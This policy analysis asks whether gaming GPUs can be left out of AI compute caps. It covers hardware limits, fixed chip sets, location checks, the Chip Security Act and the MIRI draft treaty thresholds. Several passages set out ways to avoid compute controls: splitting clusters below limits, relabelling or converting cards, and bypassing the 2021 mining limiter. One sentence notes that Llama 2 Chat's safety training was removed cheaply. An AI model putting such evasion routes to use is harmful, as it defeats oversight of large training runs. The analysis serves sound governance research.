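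A state could find the money and electricity for a training run at the scale of Grok 4, but the engineering is untested and the run could need several times more cards than the simple estimate. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP after two more years. A run of that size would require nearly 8 million RTX 5090s, about as many as all the top gaming cards in the 5% estimate. But better training methods let developers achieve more with the same compute, so a run far smaller than the largest ones could still produce a useful model.

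### Fine-tuning and running models

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one four-hundredth of what the Puro-2B run used. At the Puro-2B rate, eight RTX 5090s would finish in about seven hours. Memory would be the main difficulty. The training state takes at least 840 GB, based on the minimum Yuan and colleagues give, and most of it would have to stay in the server's main memory.

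Running a finished model takes even less memory. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model occupies 35 GB, which fits across two RTX 5090s. Separate machines can also serve different users without exchanging data.

Some training after the initial run also consists largely of running the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Prime Intellect, a company that develops internet training, used more than 800 computers to generate attempts for its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights, and it could continue while the computers were still receiving new weights.

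## Limits built into gaming cards to block other uses

A few hundred gaming cards are enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one response would be to build cards that run games at full speed but train models badly. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, and researchers and officials have since proposed limits aimed at AI.

Three tests help to judge these limits: whether they disadvantage players, whether they still work after a workshop moves the die to a new board, and whether they apply to the millions of cards people already own.

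### The mining limiter of 2021

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by having computers guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Each guess involved calculating a hash, and a card's hash rate was how many hashes it could calculate per second. Gaming cards calculated hashes quickly, so miners competed with gamers to buy them.

Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia later sold other RTX 30 cards with a similar limit under the name Lite Hash Rate. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the RTX 3060's speed as 40 to 45 million hashes per second normally and 20 to 25 million when limited.

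Nvidia also launched CMP, a separate line of mining cards with no display outputs. According to Wuebbling, these cards did not meet the specifications for gaming cards, so making them would not reduce the supply for gamers.

AnandTech doubted in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that the limit would last, because one altered driver would unlock every RTX 3060. Nvidia said the driver also had to complete a "secure handshake" with the die and the firmware, which would prevent users from removing the limit. But miners had overcome the limit by 2022.

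The limiter affected players only if they also mined. The die took part in the handshake, so a new board alone would not have removed the limit. The limiter applied only to new cards, and Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia said it was "not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold".

### Why training is harder to single out

The driver could detect Ethereum mining because every miner had to run the same published algorithm. AI training has no such fixed procedure. It relies on the same matrix multiplication as DLSS, and some graphics features also involve training. Driver-based detection of training could therefore slow down some games by mistake, and developers could rewrite their programs to avoid it.

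Nvidia could instead slow the kind of arithmetic that training uses most. It already halves the speed of 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit totals on gaming cards. Games run well with this limit, it still applies after a card is converted, and cards already in use have it. But it is too weak to stop people from training on these cards.

A stronger limit could slow training only so much, because games need a card's ordinary arithmetic cores. If Nvidia made the RTX 5090's Tensor Cores useless for training, developers could use the ordinary cores and lose only half the peak speed. The actual loss would be greater, since 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory and bandwidth as 16-bit ones. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 would still offer about 1.6 times as much peak training speed per dollar as a $30,000 H100.

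*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the US policy institute IAPS, recommends that manufacturers look for technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from datacenter accelerators. It notes that they already have a commercial reason to do so, since weaker gaming cards push companies towards more expensive products. That incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only AI chips they could sell to China.

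### The 2023 request and the fixed set

Limiting the links between cards would not slow the calculations on each card. In its October 2023 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from training large models together. Chips with such a limit could be exempt from the controls. The request covered gaming cards fast enough to fall under export classification 3A090, such as the RTX 4090, though it was not specifically about gaming cards.

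The bureau gave an example in which up to 256 AI accelerators, with their processors and network adapters, would form a set. They could communicate quickly with one another, but traffic between the set and the outside could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and would store the key in a tamperproof part of the silicon. The bureau also asked how long such designs would take to develop, what they would cost and whether anyone would want to buy them.

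*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, discusses two ways to limit what chips can do and examines how attackers might defeat them. One of these, the fixed set, allows chips to communicate at high speed only with a group chosen in advance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version that caps the number of connected chips, or their total bandwidth, without fixing which chips belong together.

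For a gaming card, the set could be the card and the computer it is in. The design would then work as follows:

1. When the computer starts, the parts of the set check one another's signatures.
2. The card connects to the processor and main memory at full speed, so games load as usual.
3. The finished picture goes to the monitor through the video port, which the limit does not cover.
4. Data for online games and downloads comes from outside the set. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second carries 0.125 GB/s, an eighth of the limit.
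5. In a cluster, every computer is a separate set, so the cards' gradients have to cross the slow connection.

The effect depends on how slow that connection is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes datacenter network equipment with a physical switch between normal speed and a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second. The table compares that low speed with the bureau's limit. The gradient figures assume plain data parallelism with 16-bit gradients.

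| Data crossing the limit | Amount | Time at 1 GB/s | Time at 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's 1,000-word answer | 6 KB | Under a millisecond | 0.05 seconds |
| One gradient exchange, 2B model | 7.7 GB | 8 seconds | 17 hours |
| One gradient exchange, 70B model | 280 GB | 5 minutes | 26 days |
| A large game download | 100 GB | 100 seconds | 9 days |

At 1 GB/s, the Puro-2B run would still have been possible, but only a third to half as fast. An update on 96 cards took about 4 seconds, and exchanging data at that rate would have taken nearly 8. The lower limit would stop ordinary training across sets but still let people use finished models, because text takes up so little data. However, it would be unacceptable on a gaming computer, where a game would take days to download.

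### Where to enforce the limit

The fixed set suits datacenter accelerators better than gaming cards. An H100 has separate NVLink connections to other GPUs, which Nvidia could restrict without slowing the link to the rest of the computer. A gaming card uses one PCIe connection for everything. Nvidia already disables direct transfers between gaming cards, so gradients pass through main memory, and the card can't control whether they go from there to a disk or a network.

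The processor and network adapter would therefore also have to belong to the set, as in the bureau's example. In a gaming computer, these parts often come from different companies, and owners replace them. A permanent set would prevent upgrades and make it hard to sell a card second-hand. If owners could form new sets, cluster builders might be able to do so too.

The bureau's example also allows a limit in only one direction, which could avoid this problem. Games send a lot of data to the card but usually little back, since the picture leaves through the video port. A manufacturer could cap only the data leaving the card over PCIe, without involving any other part. Some players would notice the cap, because many gaming laptops send finished frames back through main memory, and uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames per second takes about 2 GB/s, twice the bureau's limit.

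Newer training methods would weaken either version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest near-term benefits that may shrink rapidly as distributed training improves. It also warns that a developer could split a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit, and recommends combining fixed sets with measures that track total computing use.

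If a run like Puro-2B used DiLoCo and exchanged data every 500 steps, sending 7.7 GB at 1 GB/s would add less than 1% to the training time. But each set would need a full copy of the model, so a set with one gaming card could train only a small model this way unless it moved much of the training state to main memory. The fixed set would therefore restrict large models more than small ones.

The limit would survive a die transplant if the die held both the key and the circuit that enforces the limit, because both would move to the new board with the die. A limit in the firmware or driver would be much weaker, since workshops and researchers already modify both.

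A limit built into the die could not apply to cards already sold. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) raises the possibility of retrofitting consumer chips, if the authorities can find them. It also suggests looking for undeclared datacenters or regulating the high-capacity network switches that connect many computers. Rules on switches would also cover clusters of old or converted cards, and would affect few gamers because home networks do not use such equipment. But ordinary datacenters also use these switches, so regulators would have to distinguish their purchases from those of someone building an AI cluster.

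*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that engineers have examined few of the mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

### The industry's reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) opposed building such controls into chips. The association, which includes Nvidia, warned that foreign customers would avoid US chips for fear that the US government could monitor their use. China's internet regulator later raised a similar concern. A fixed set need not report anything, but a foreign buyer might find that hard to verify.

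The association also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year. That figure includes every kind of chip, while manufacturers shipped about 44 million graphics boards in 2025. Only a small share of those boards were fast enough to fall under the export controls.

The bureau had separately asked how to define chips that are not designed or marketed for datacenters. In response, the association proposed excluding mass-market products, meaning those that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install without much help. A retail RTX 5090 would qualify even if its buyer planned to remove the die, so the exclusion would spare players any technical limit but would not stop conversions.

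### Location checks in Congress

Members of Congress have focused on where chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced that May, would require security mechanisms for controlled chips to help detect smuggling. One option is a ping, in which a server sends the chip a message and times the reply:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

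Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A secret key in the chip can prevent another device from answering for it.

The 2025 bill defines the chips it covers by export classification, with no exception for gaming. It would therefore cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which are among the "small number of high-end gaming chips" that the Bureau of Industry and Security has described as subject to notification. It would not cover the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, which score just below the limit. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce narrow the definition to products marketed for AI datacenters, which could exclude all gaming cards.

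Later versions of the Chip Security Act are more flexible about the method. An August 2025 amendment in the U.S. House (2025) specified location verification before export. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version also allows periodic inspections, and objects that inspections at predictable times would let owners move chips beforehand. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a 2026 proposal to add the measure to the annual defence bill, would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms.

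In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him summarizing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment.

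As of 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of one advocacy group said there was as much as a 65% chance that Congress would pass at least a couple of the pending chip measures.

Location checks would not slow games, but they would reveal roughly where a player lives. They would also produce many false alarms, because gaming computers are often switched off or offline. Inspections would be even less practical for cards in private homes. Location checks also do not limit training, since a cluster of RTX 5090s in a permitted country would pass. A ping accurate only to hundreds of kilometres could not distinguish a warehouse full of cards from players' homes in the same region.

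A workshop that moves a GPU die to a new board would leave behind a tracker on the original board, but not a key built into the die. Cards already sold are harder to cover. The 2025 bill allows software and firmware mechanisms, which a manufacturer might be able to add to existing cards through an update. The August 2025 amendment also covers transfers within a foreign country, so in principle it could apply when a Chinese workshop resells an older card. But the workshop would have little reason to install the update, and US officials would have few ways to make it do so.

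## Whether a compute cap could exempt gaming chips

A limit built into new cards does little about the millions that people already own. The simplest way to spare players would be to leave gaming chips out of a compute cap altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Regulators can tell gaming chips apart from AI chips.
2. Gaming chips are poor at frontier training.
3. The cards are too scattered for anyone to gather them unseen.
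4. Covering them would burden millions of people who only want to play games.

If all four are true, an exemption would spare a lot of people and cost the cap very little.

### Telling the chips apart

Gaming chips and datacenter AI chips look easy to tell apart at the extremes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on AI training, separates "ML chips" from consumer cards by how fast they can communicate with other chips. Datacenter AI chips are also rare, making up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to estimates in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024).

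Products between gaming cards and datacenter chips complicate a rule based on links. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card trains much faster than the RTX 5090 but shares its die and also lacks NVLink, so the rule would exempt both. It would also exempt the three million RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese technology companies have reportedly ordered. If each scores just under the US export limit of 4,800 Total Processing Performance (TPP), the order comes to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents by that measure.

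Supporters of an exemption can reply that a law only has to sort finished products, which US export officials already do by looking at how the maker designed and marketed a card. But a workshop can change a card after the sale. The distinction between gaming and AI hardware holds for an H100 and a retail RTX 5090, but it is much weaker for cards that share a die, where the difference is the maker's settings and the board around the chip.

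### Weakness at frontier training

The premise behind an exemption is well supported for the largest training runs. A run the size of Grok 4's would need at least 310,000 RTX 5090s for 90 days, while the best-documented cluster of these cards had 96.

However, a strict cap would apply to much smaller runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. About 620 RTX 5090s could reach the proposed limit in 90 days, so the cards' weakness at frontier scale would do little to prevent violations.

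A law could exempt gaming chips and still ban large training runs on any hardware, but the ban would be hard to enforce on the exempt chips. Inspectors can't see a training run from outside but can look for chips, which is why most designs for a cap monitor hardware. Sastry and colleagues add that the performance penalty of linking many gaming cards may not be enough to deter a motivated actor.

Better training methods would also weaken the premise over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would start by monitoring clusters larger than 16 H100s, which is equivalent to about 38 RTX 5090s by TPP. If the size that needed monitoring shrank at the same rate, it would reach a single card in a little over three years:

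Years = ln(37.8) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 3.3

Measured by BF16 rate, it would take about 3.9 years. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research behind this trend, partly because consumer computers would otherwise become dangerous. An exemption for gaming chips that was safe at first would stay safe only if those restrictions worked.

A cap on training also does little to prevent changes to finished models. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. A compute limit low enough to prevent that would cover almost every gaming computer, so the risk is a reason to use other policies, not to reject the exemption.

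### Gathering cards unseen

A very large cluster of gaming cards would be easier to find than a datacenter of the same capacity, because it would draw about four times as much power. Scher and colleagues estimate how long authorities would need to find and register clusters of different sizes once an agreement took effect. The table converts those cluster sizes into the equivalent number of RTX 5090s, based on BF16 throughput.

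| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | RTX 5090s | Power drawn by the cards | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47,000 | 27 MW | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 4,700 | 2.7 MW | Day 10 |
| 100 | 470 | 270 kW | Day 100 |
| 16 | 76 | 44 kW | Year 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 kW | Never |

The 620 cards needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP fall between the second and third rows. Authorities might therefore need almost the full 90 days of the run to find them. Satellites would not help much, since Scher and colleagues consider them unreliable at 1,000 H100-equivalents and do not count on them at 100.

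At that size, the search would depend on inspections, interviews, informers and sales records. Sales records work well for H100s, which go to a limited number of companies through server makers. The records would be much more scattered for a buyer who collected RTX 5090s from shops and second-hand sellers. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem and would monitor repair shops and informal resellers as well as smugglers.

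The conversion workshops in China are some evidence for the opposite view. Reporters and leakers have filmed them, so a government that wanted to find them probably could. This reasoning doesn't apply to a government hiding its own project. The premise is sound for hundreds of thousands of cards but unconvincing for a few hundred.

### The burden on owners

Shavit writes that enforcing rules on small-scale AI at the hardware level would mean policing how people use their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues, who want far stricter limits, agree that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong and doubt it would be possible.

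This is the strongest of the four premises, but it supports exempting people who own few chips rather than exempting gaming chips themselves. Someone with one RTX 5090 has 0.42 H100-equivalents by TPP. A rule that started at 16 H100-equivalents would not apply to that person even if it counted the card as an AI chip, but it would apply to a company with a hundred of them. Regulators could therefore include gaming chips in a cap without monitoring everyone who owns one.

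### What the main proposals say

Under Shavit's design, datacenter chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check what the owner had done. The design exempts consumer devices, and he acknowledged that chips outside the system set a minimum size for the training runs it can reliably detect. He also thought licence terms would help keep consumer cards out of datacenters, but Nvidia's driver licence has not prevented Chinese companies from putting them there.

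Sastry and colleagues recommend that policies controlling computing power exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI, the first of their five proposed safeguards. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end datacenter products. But they warn that consumer and AI computing may become harder to separate, and that nothing fundamental prevents training on many linked gaming GPUs. They expect "ungovernable" hardware to become more capable over time, and suggest using the hardware that governments can control to build defences before then. They also recommend reviewing the controls at least once a year.

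*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an early paper, drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The MIRI draft gives the most detail. It sets three limits on training runs.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | RTX 5090s that would reach it in 90 days |
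|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above this need approval from US and Chinese inspectors | About 6 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on more training than this for models that predate the agreement | About 62 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any run above this | About 620 |

Scher and colleagues chose the lowest limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they note that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. The Puro-2B run used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed approval.

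The draft also requires owners to keep any large cluster of chips in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is large if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or 1,280 GB of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their computers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task.

Gaming cards could fall under this rule. The draft's definition of an AI chip covers chips designed mainly for AI and "may also include hardware that was not originally designed for AI uses". In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they rely on a cluster's total capacity. If the chips could be set up to train or run AI and their combined capacity exceeds the limit, the owner must accept monitoring.

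This works for small numbers of existing cards, which can stay where they are. The draft is less clear about new cards. It would require every new AI chip to be tracked from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. If a gaming die counted as an AI chip, the draft, read literally, would leave no way to sell it to a player at home. Other articles would ban the unauthorised salvage of parts from broken AI chips and restrict research into faster AI chips. The research restrictions could hold back new generations of gaming cards.

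Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this. In their notes on factories, they suggest recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their matrix units, among other features. Gaming cards have matrix units but no HBM. The RTX PRO 6000 also lacks HBM, so an HBM-based factory test would let through this powerful professional card along with the gaming version. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

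### Bills and drafts in the United States

US proposals mostly set their scope by the building, the model or the size of the purchase, so they do not need a definition of a gaming chip.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI datacenters until Congress passed safety laws. A site counts as an AI datacenter if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling.

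A building full of converted gaming cards could avoid the power test. Eight RTX 5090s draw 4.6 kilowatts, so a rack with three such servers needs about 14 kilowatts for its cards and would probably stay below 20 in total, and cards with blower coolers are cooled by air. An owner could install tens of thousands of cards this way, and regulators would have to rely on the phrase "at scale", which the bill's definition does not explain. The bill's export ban also depends on use, so it would cover any computer hardware meant for an AI datacenter or large-scale AI, but not a card meant for gaming.

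Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary gives no chip or compute threshold.

That approach could still affect owners of gaming cards. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill, points out that the bill would also forbid possessing a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Someone who legally owns an RTX 5090 might therefore break the law by downloading a sufficiently capable model to run on it.

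Other texts use thresholds high enough to leave players far below them:

- Congress Docket, an unofficial summary site, describes a 2025 Senate bill that defines advanced AI by training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 62,000 RTX 5090s for 90 days.
- A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a covered data center by the theoretical maximum capacity of machines in one place, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations. At one such calculation per second, about 60,000 RTX 5090s would reach it by their dense 4-bit rate, or 477,000 by their BF16 rate.
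- Fudan University describes a leaked US export proposal from March 2026, since withdrawn, that would have set licence terms by the total computing power a company bought. The lowest tier reportedly covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200 in BF16, that is nearly 11,000 RTX 5090s.

These thresholds suit rules aimed at the largest developers. A cap as strict as the MIRI draft has to cover clusters hundreds of times smaller, where gaming cards matter more.

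### Four places to draw the line

A cap could sort chips by the label on the product, by the speed of each chip, by the total power of a cluster or by the dies that leave the factory. The table shows how each choice treats four difficult cases. It uses the US export limit of 4,800 for speed per chip and the MIRI draft's limits for clusters.

| Hard case | Product label | Speed per chip | Cluster total | Dies at the factory |
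|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 D, cut to a TPP of 4,750 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered in groups of 41 or more | Counts as one GB202 |
| Converted RTX 4090 with 48 GB | Exempt if it keeps its original label | Covered | Covered in groups of 27 or more | Counted when new; conversion adds nothing |
| GB202 die | Exempt as an RTX 5090, covered as an RTX PRO 6000 | Covered as either card | Covered in groups of 38 or 14, depending on the card | Counted before anyone knows which card it will become |
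| 96-card Puro-2B cluster | Exempt | Each card covered, but not because of the cluster | Covered | 96 dies counted, but the cluster goes unnoticed |

### Product labels

A label is the easiest test for players and shops. Anyone could buy a GeForce card, and nobody would have to measure it.

A blanket exemption for gaming chips is also the easiest to exploit. The 96-card Puro-2B cluster would remain exempt even if it grew to 96,000 cards. Nvidia would have no reason to make slower versions such as the RTX 5090 D, because its fastest gaming card would be exempt too.

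A law could apply the test again after a conversion, so that a card rebuilt and advertised for servers lost its exemption. That would cover the 48 GB RTX 4090, but only if regulators could find the workshop or its advertisements. A company that converted cards for its own use would not need to advertise.

### Speed per chip

A limit on each chip is harder to avoid by relabelling. A limit of 4,800 would cover both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, whatever their makers called them.

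A compute cap would exempt any card built to score just below it. 136 RTX 5090 Ds have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the 96 cards in the Puro-2B cluster, and buying the 40 extra cards would be harder for a student than for a state. The cap also doesn't count memory, so an RTX 4090 D modified to have 48 GB would stay exempt.

Changing the limit does not solve the problem. A limit of one full H100-equivalent would exempt every gaming card, no matter how many were used together. A limit low enough to include the RTX 5090 D would also cover cards in ordinary gaming computers.

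A fixed limit would also affect more players over time. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. If each of the next two generations brought the same increase, the card two generations after the RTX 5080 would score about 5,800, up from 3,602, and exceed the limit. Regulators would have to keep raising the limit, which would exempt more powerful clusters each time, or require permission for new mid-priced cards.

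### Total power of a cluster

A cluster limit ignores labels and the speed of individual chips until someone collects enough of them. For RTX 5090s, the MIRI draft's limit works out as follows:

By BF16 rate: 16 × 989 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 75.5, so 76 cards exceed it

By TPP: 16 × 15,824 ÷ 6,704 ≈ 37.8, so 38 cards exceed it

By memory: 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40, so 41 cards exceed it

The draft adds up the chips' TPP, so the number that applies is 38. The 96-card Puro-2B cluster exceeds the limit by every measure, with about 41 H100-equivalents by TPP, 20 by BF16 rate and 3,072 GB of memory.

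| Card | Cards needed to exceed the TPP limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5090 D | 54 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB | 48 | 27 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 |

The memory limit matters in the hard cases. Converted cards reach it much earlier than ordinary ones, and it removes most of the advantage the RTX 5090 D gets from Nvidia having reduced its AI speed.

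Measuring the limit in TPP makes it stricter for gaming cards than for datacenter accelerators. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could complete 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the Puro-2B rate, 37 RTX 5090s would need about two weeks for the first and four years for the second. This gives regulators a margin of safety, and players with one or two cards would not notice the stricter limit.

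Scher and colleagues argue that their limit would rarely affect individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards can reach the limit for less. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would cost about $76,000 at the launch price, or $323,000 at the October 2026 price of $8,500 each. Twenty-seven converted RTX 4090s would cost about $90,000 at the usual Chinese price. These are still large sums for a hobby, but a small company or university department could afford them.

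The rule would also cover some places that have nothing to do with AI. A gaming café with 81 computers, each with a 16 GB card, would exceed the memory limit if those cards counted as AI chips. So could a shop with 41 RTX 5090s in stock. The draft lets inspectors use lighter checks at sites unlikely to be used for AI, but a café owner would still have to register. A better rule might exempt computers that customers use in person, subject to occasional inspections.

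Splitting a cluster is the obvious way around the limit. The first part of the Puro-2B training run used only 24 cards, or about 10 H100-equivalents by TPP. At the same speed, those 24 cards could have finished the whole run in about 33 days without forming a covered cluster. The run would still have been illegal without approval, but nobody would have been monitoring the hardware.

Two sites with 37 RTX 5090s each could also train a model together. Over a connection just under 25 gigabits per second, they could exchange the gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model in about 2.6 seconds, less than the roughly four seconds of arithmetic each update would need. The MIRI draft forbids this because it counts chips that share a task as one cluster at any link speed. The same rule would also cover volunteers training a model over the internet. But it would be difficult to prove that two small sites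 were cooperating, and the draft projects that registering every cluster near the limit will take two years.

They would also ask governments to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. If that applies to each purchase, a buyer would need to order at least three RTX 5090s at once to be monitored. The rule would not affect most players, and a company buying in bulk would have to make many small purchases or use other people's names to avoid monitoring.

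### Dies leaving the factory

A limit on factory output applies where the supply chain is most concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI. Inspectors there could count GB202 dies before any were built into gaming cards, and later changes to the board or memory would not affect the count.

But they could not tell where each die would end up, because the manufacturer decides that after testing the die. If the October rumour that Tom's Hardware reported is right, Nvidia has already diverted the whole supply of GB202 dies from gaming cards without changing the design.

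The count also depends on how an agreement scores the die. By TPP, a GB202 counts as 0.30 H100-equivalents in an RTX 5090 D, 0.42 in an RTX 5090 and 0.51 in an RTX PRO 6000. If the agreement scores the finished card, makers can lower the score by switching off features, and the limit then depends on those features staying off. Scoring every die by the most powerful card its design allows avoids this but overcounts flawed dies that could never have gone into a PRO 6000.

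A limit on chip output does not cover cards already sold or track where new ones go. The 96 dies in the Puro-2B cluster would count toward the limit, but the count would not reveal that they were being used together. An output limit can therefore support a cluster limit but not replace one.

### Gaming dies under an output cap

The MIRI draft would let governments limit the number of AI chips made each year. Governments could treat gaming dies in three ways. If 5% of the 44 million graphics boards shipped in a year used a die like the GB202, that would be roughly 2.2 million cards, equal to 0.93 million H100-equivalents by TPP or 0.47 million by BF16 rate.

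Under a full exemption, factories could make as many gaming dies as they could sell. Today the exempt amount would look small, since Epoch AI's figures imply that the world added about 25 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in the past year. The exemption would matter more under a tighter cap. If governments cut AI chip production to 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the exempt gaming cards would nearly double the total, measured by TPP.

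Chipmakers could exploit an exemption for gaming chips by moving production from datacenter dies to large gaming dies, which workshops could then adapt for AI training. Even if chipmakers did not do this, AI companies could buy gaming cards themselves. An exemption meant to protect players would spare them new rules, but it could also raise card prices above today's, because players would have to compete with AI companies. An RTX 5090 now matches an H100 on speed per dollar at about $6,350, and that break-even price would rise in proportion if a cap made the H100 more expensive.

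Counting every die by capability closes the gap, since a GB202 would use up the same allowance whatever its label. Makers would then try to get low scores for their dies. They could switch off AI features and find a way to restore them later, or split a large design into several small dies if the rules ignored small ones.

Players would probably pay the most if gaming chips counted toward the cap, because a company with a fixed allowance would use it on the products that earn the most. An RTX 5090 would have to sell for about $12,700, more than six times its launch price, to bring in as much per H100-equivalent as a $30,000 H100, so Nvidia would have little reason to make one.

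Regulators could soften a compute cap by counting only dies above a certain capability. If the RTX 5080 fell below that threshold, players would lose only the top model, much as the October rumour describes. But the exempt chips could still go into clusters, and it takes only 4.4 RTX 5080s to match the TPP of one H100.

**A separate gaming quota.** Governments could instead allow a fixed number of large gaming dies each year, outside the limit for AI chips. They could require makers to sell the dies as finished cards, with a limit on how many each customer may buy. The quota would set a known maximum on the computing power that could be diverted to AI. If all 2.2 million cards went into AI clusters, they would add at most 0.47 million H100-equivalents in a year, measured by BF16 rate.

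A quota would invite other kinds of abuse. Manufacturers would have an incentive to exaggerate players' demand when governments set the quota. Bulk buyers could recruit people to buy cards for them, as ticket resellers do, and workshops could collect second-hand cards. Players would keep access to fast cards but could face shortages whenever a popular new model came out. Purchase limits would also require some check on who was buying.

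Diverting 14% of the quota would supply the 310,000 cards that a Grok 4-sized run needs in theory. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 620 cards, less than 0.03% of the quota. No realistic limit on gaming production could prevent the diversion of so few cards, so enforcing a cap at this lower threshold would depend on finding clusters after someone had built them.
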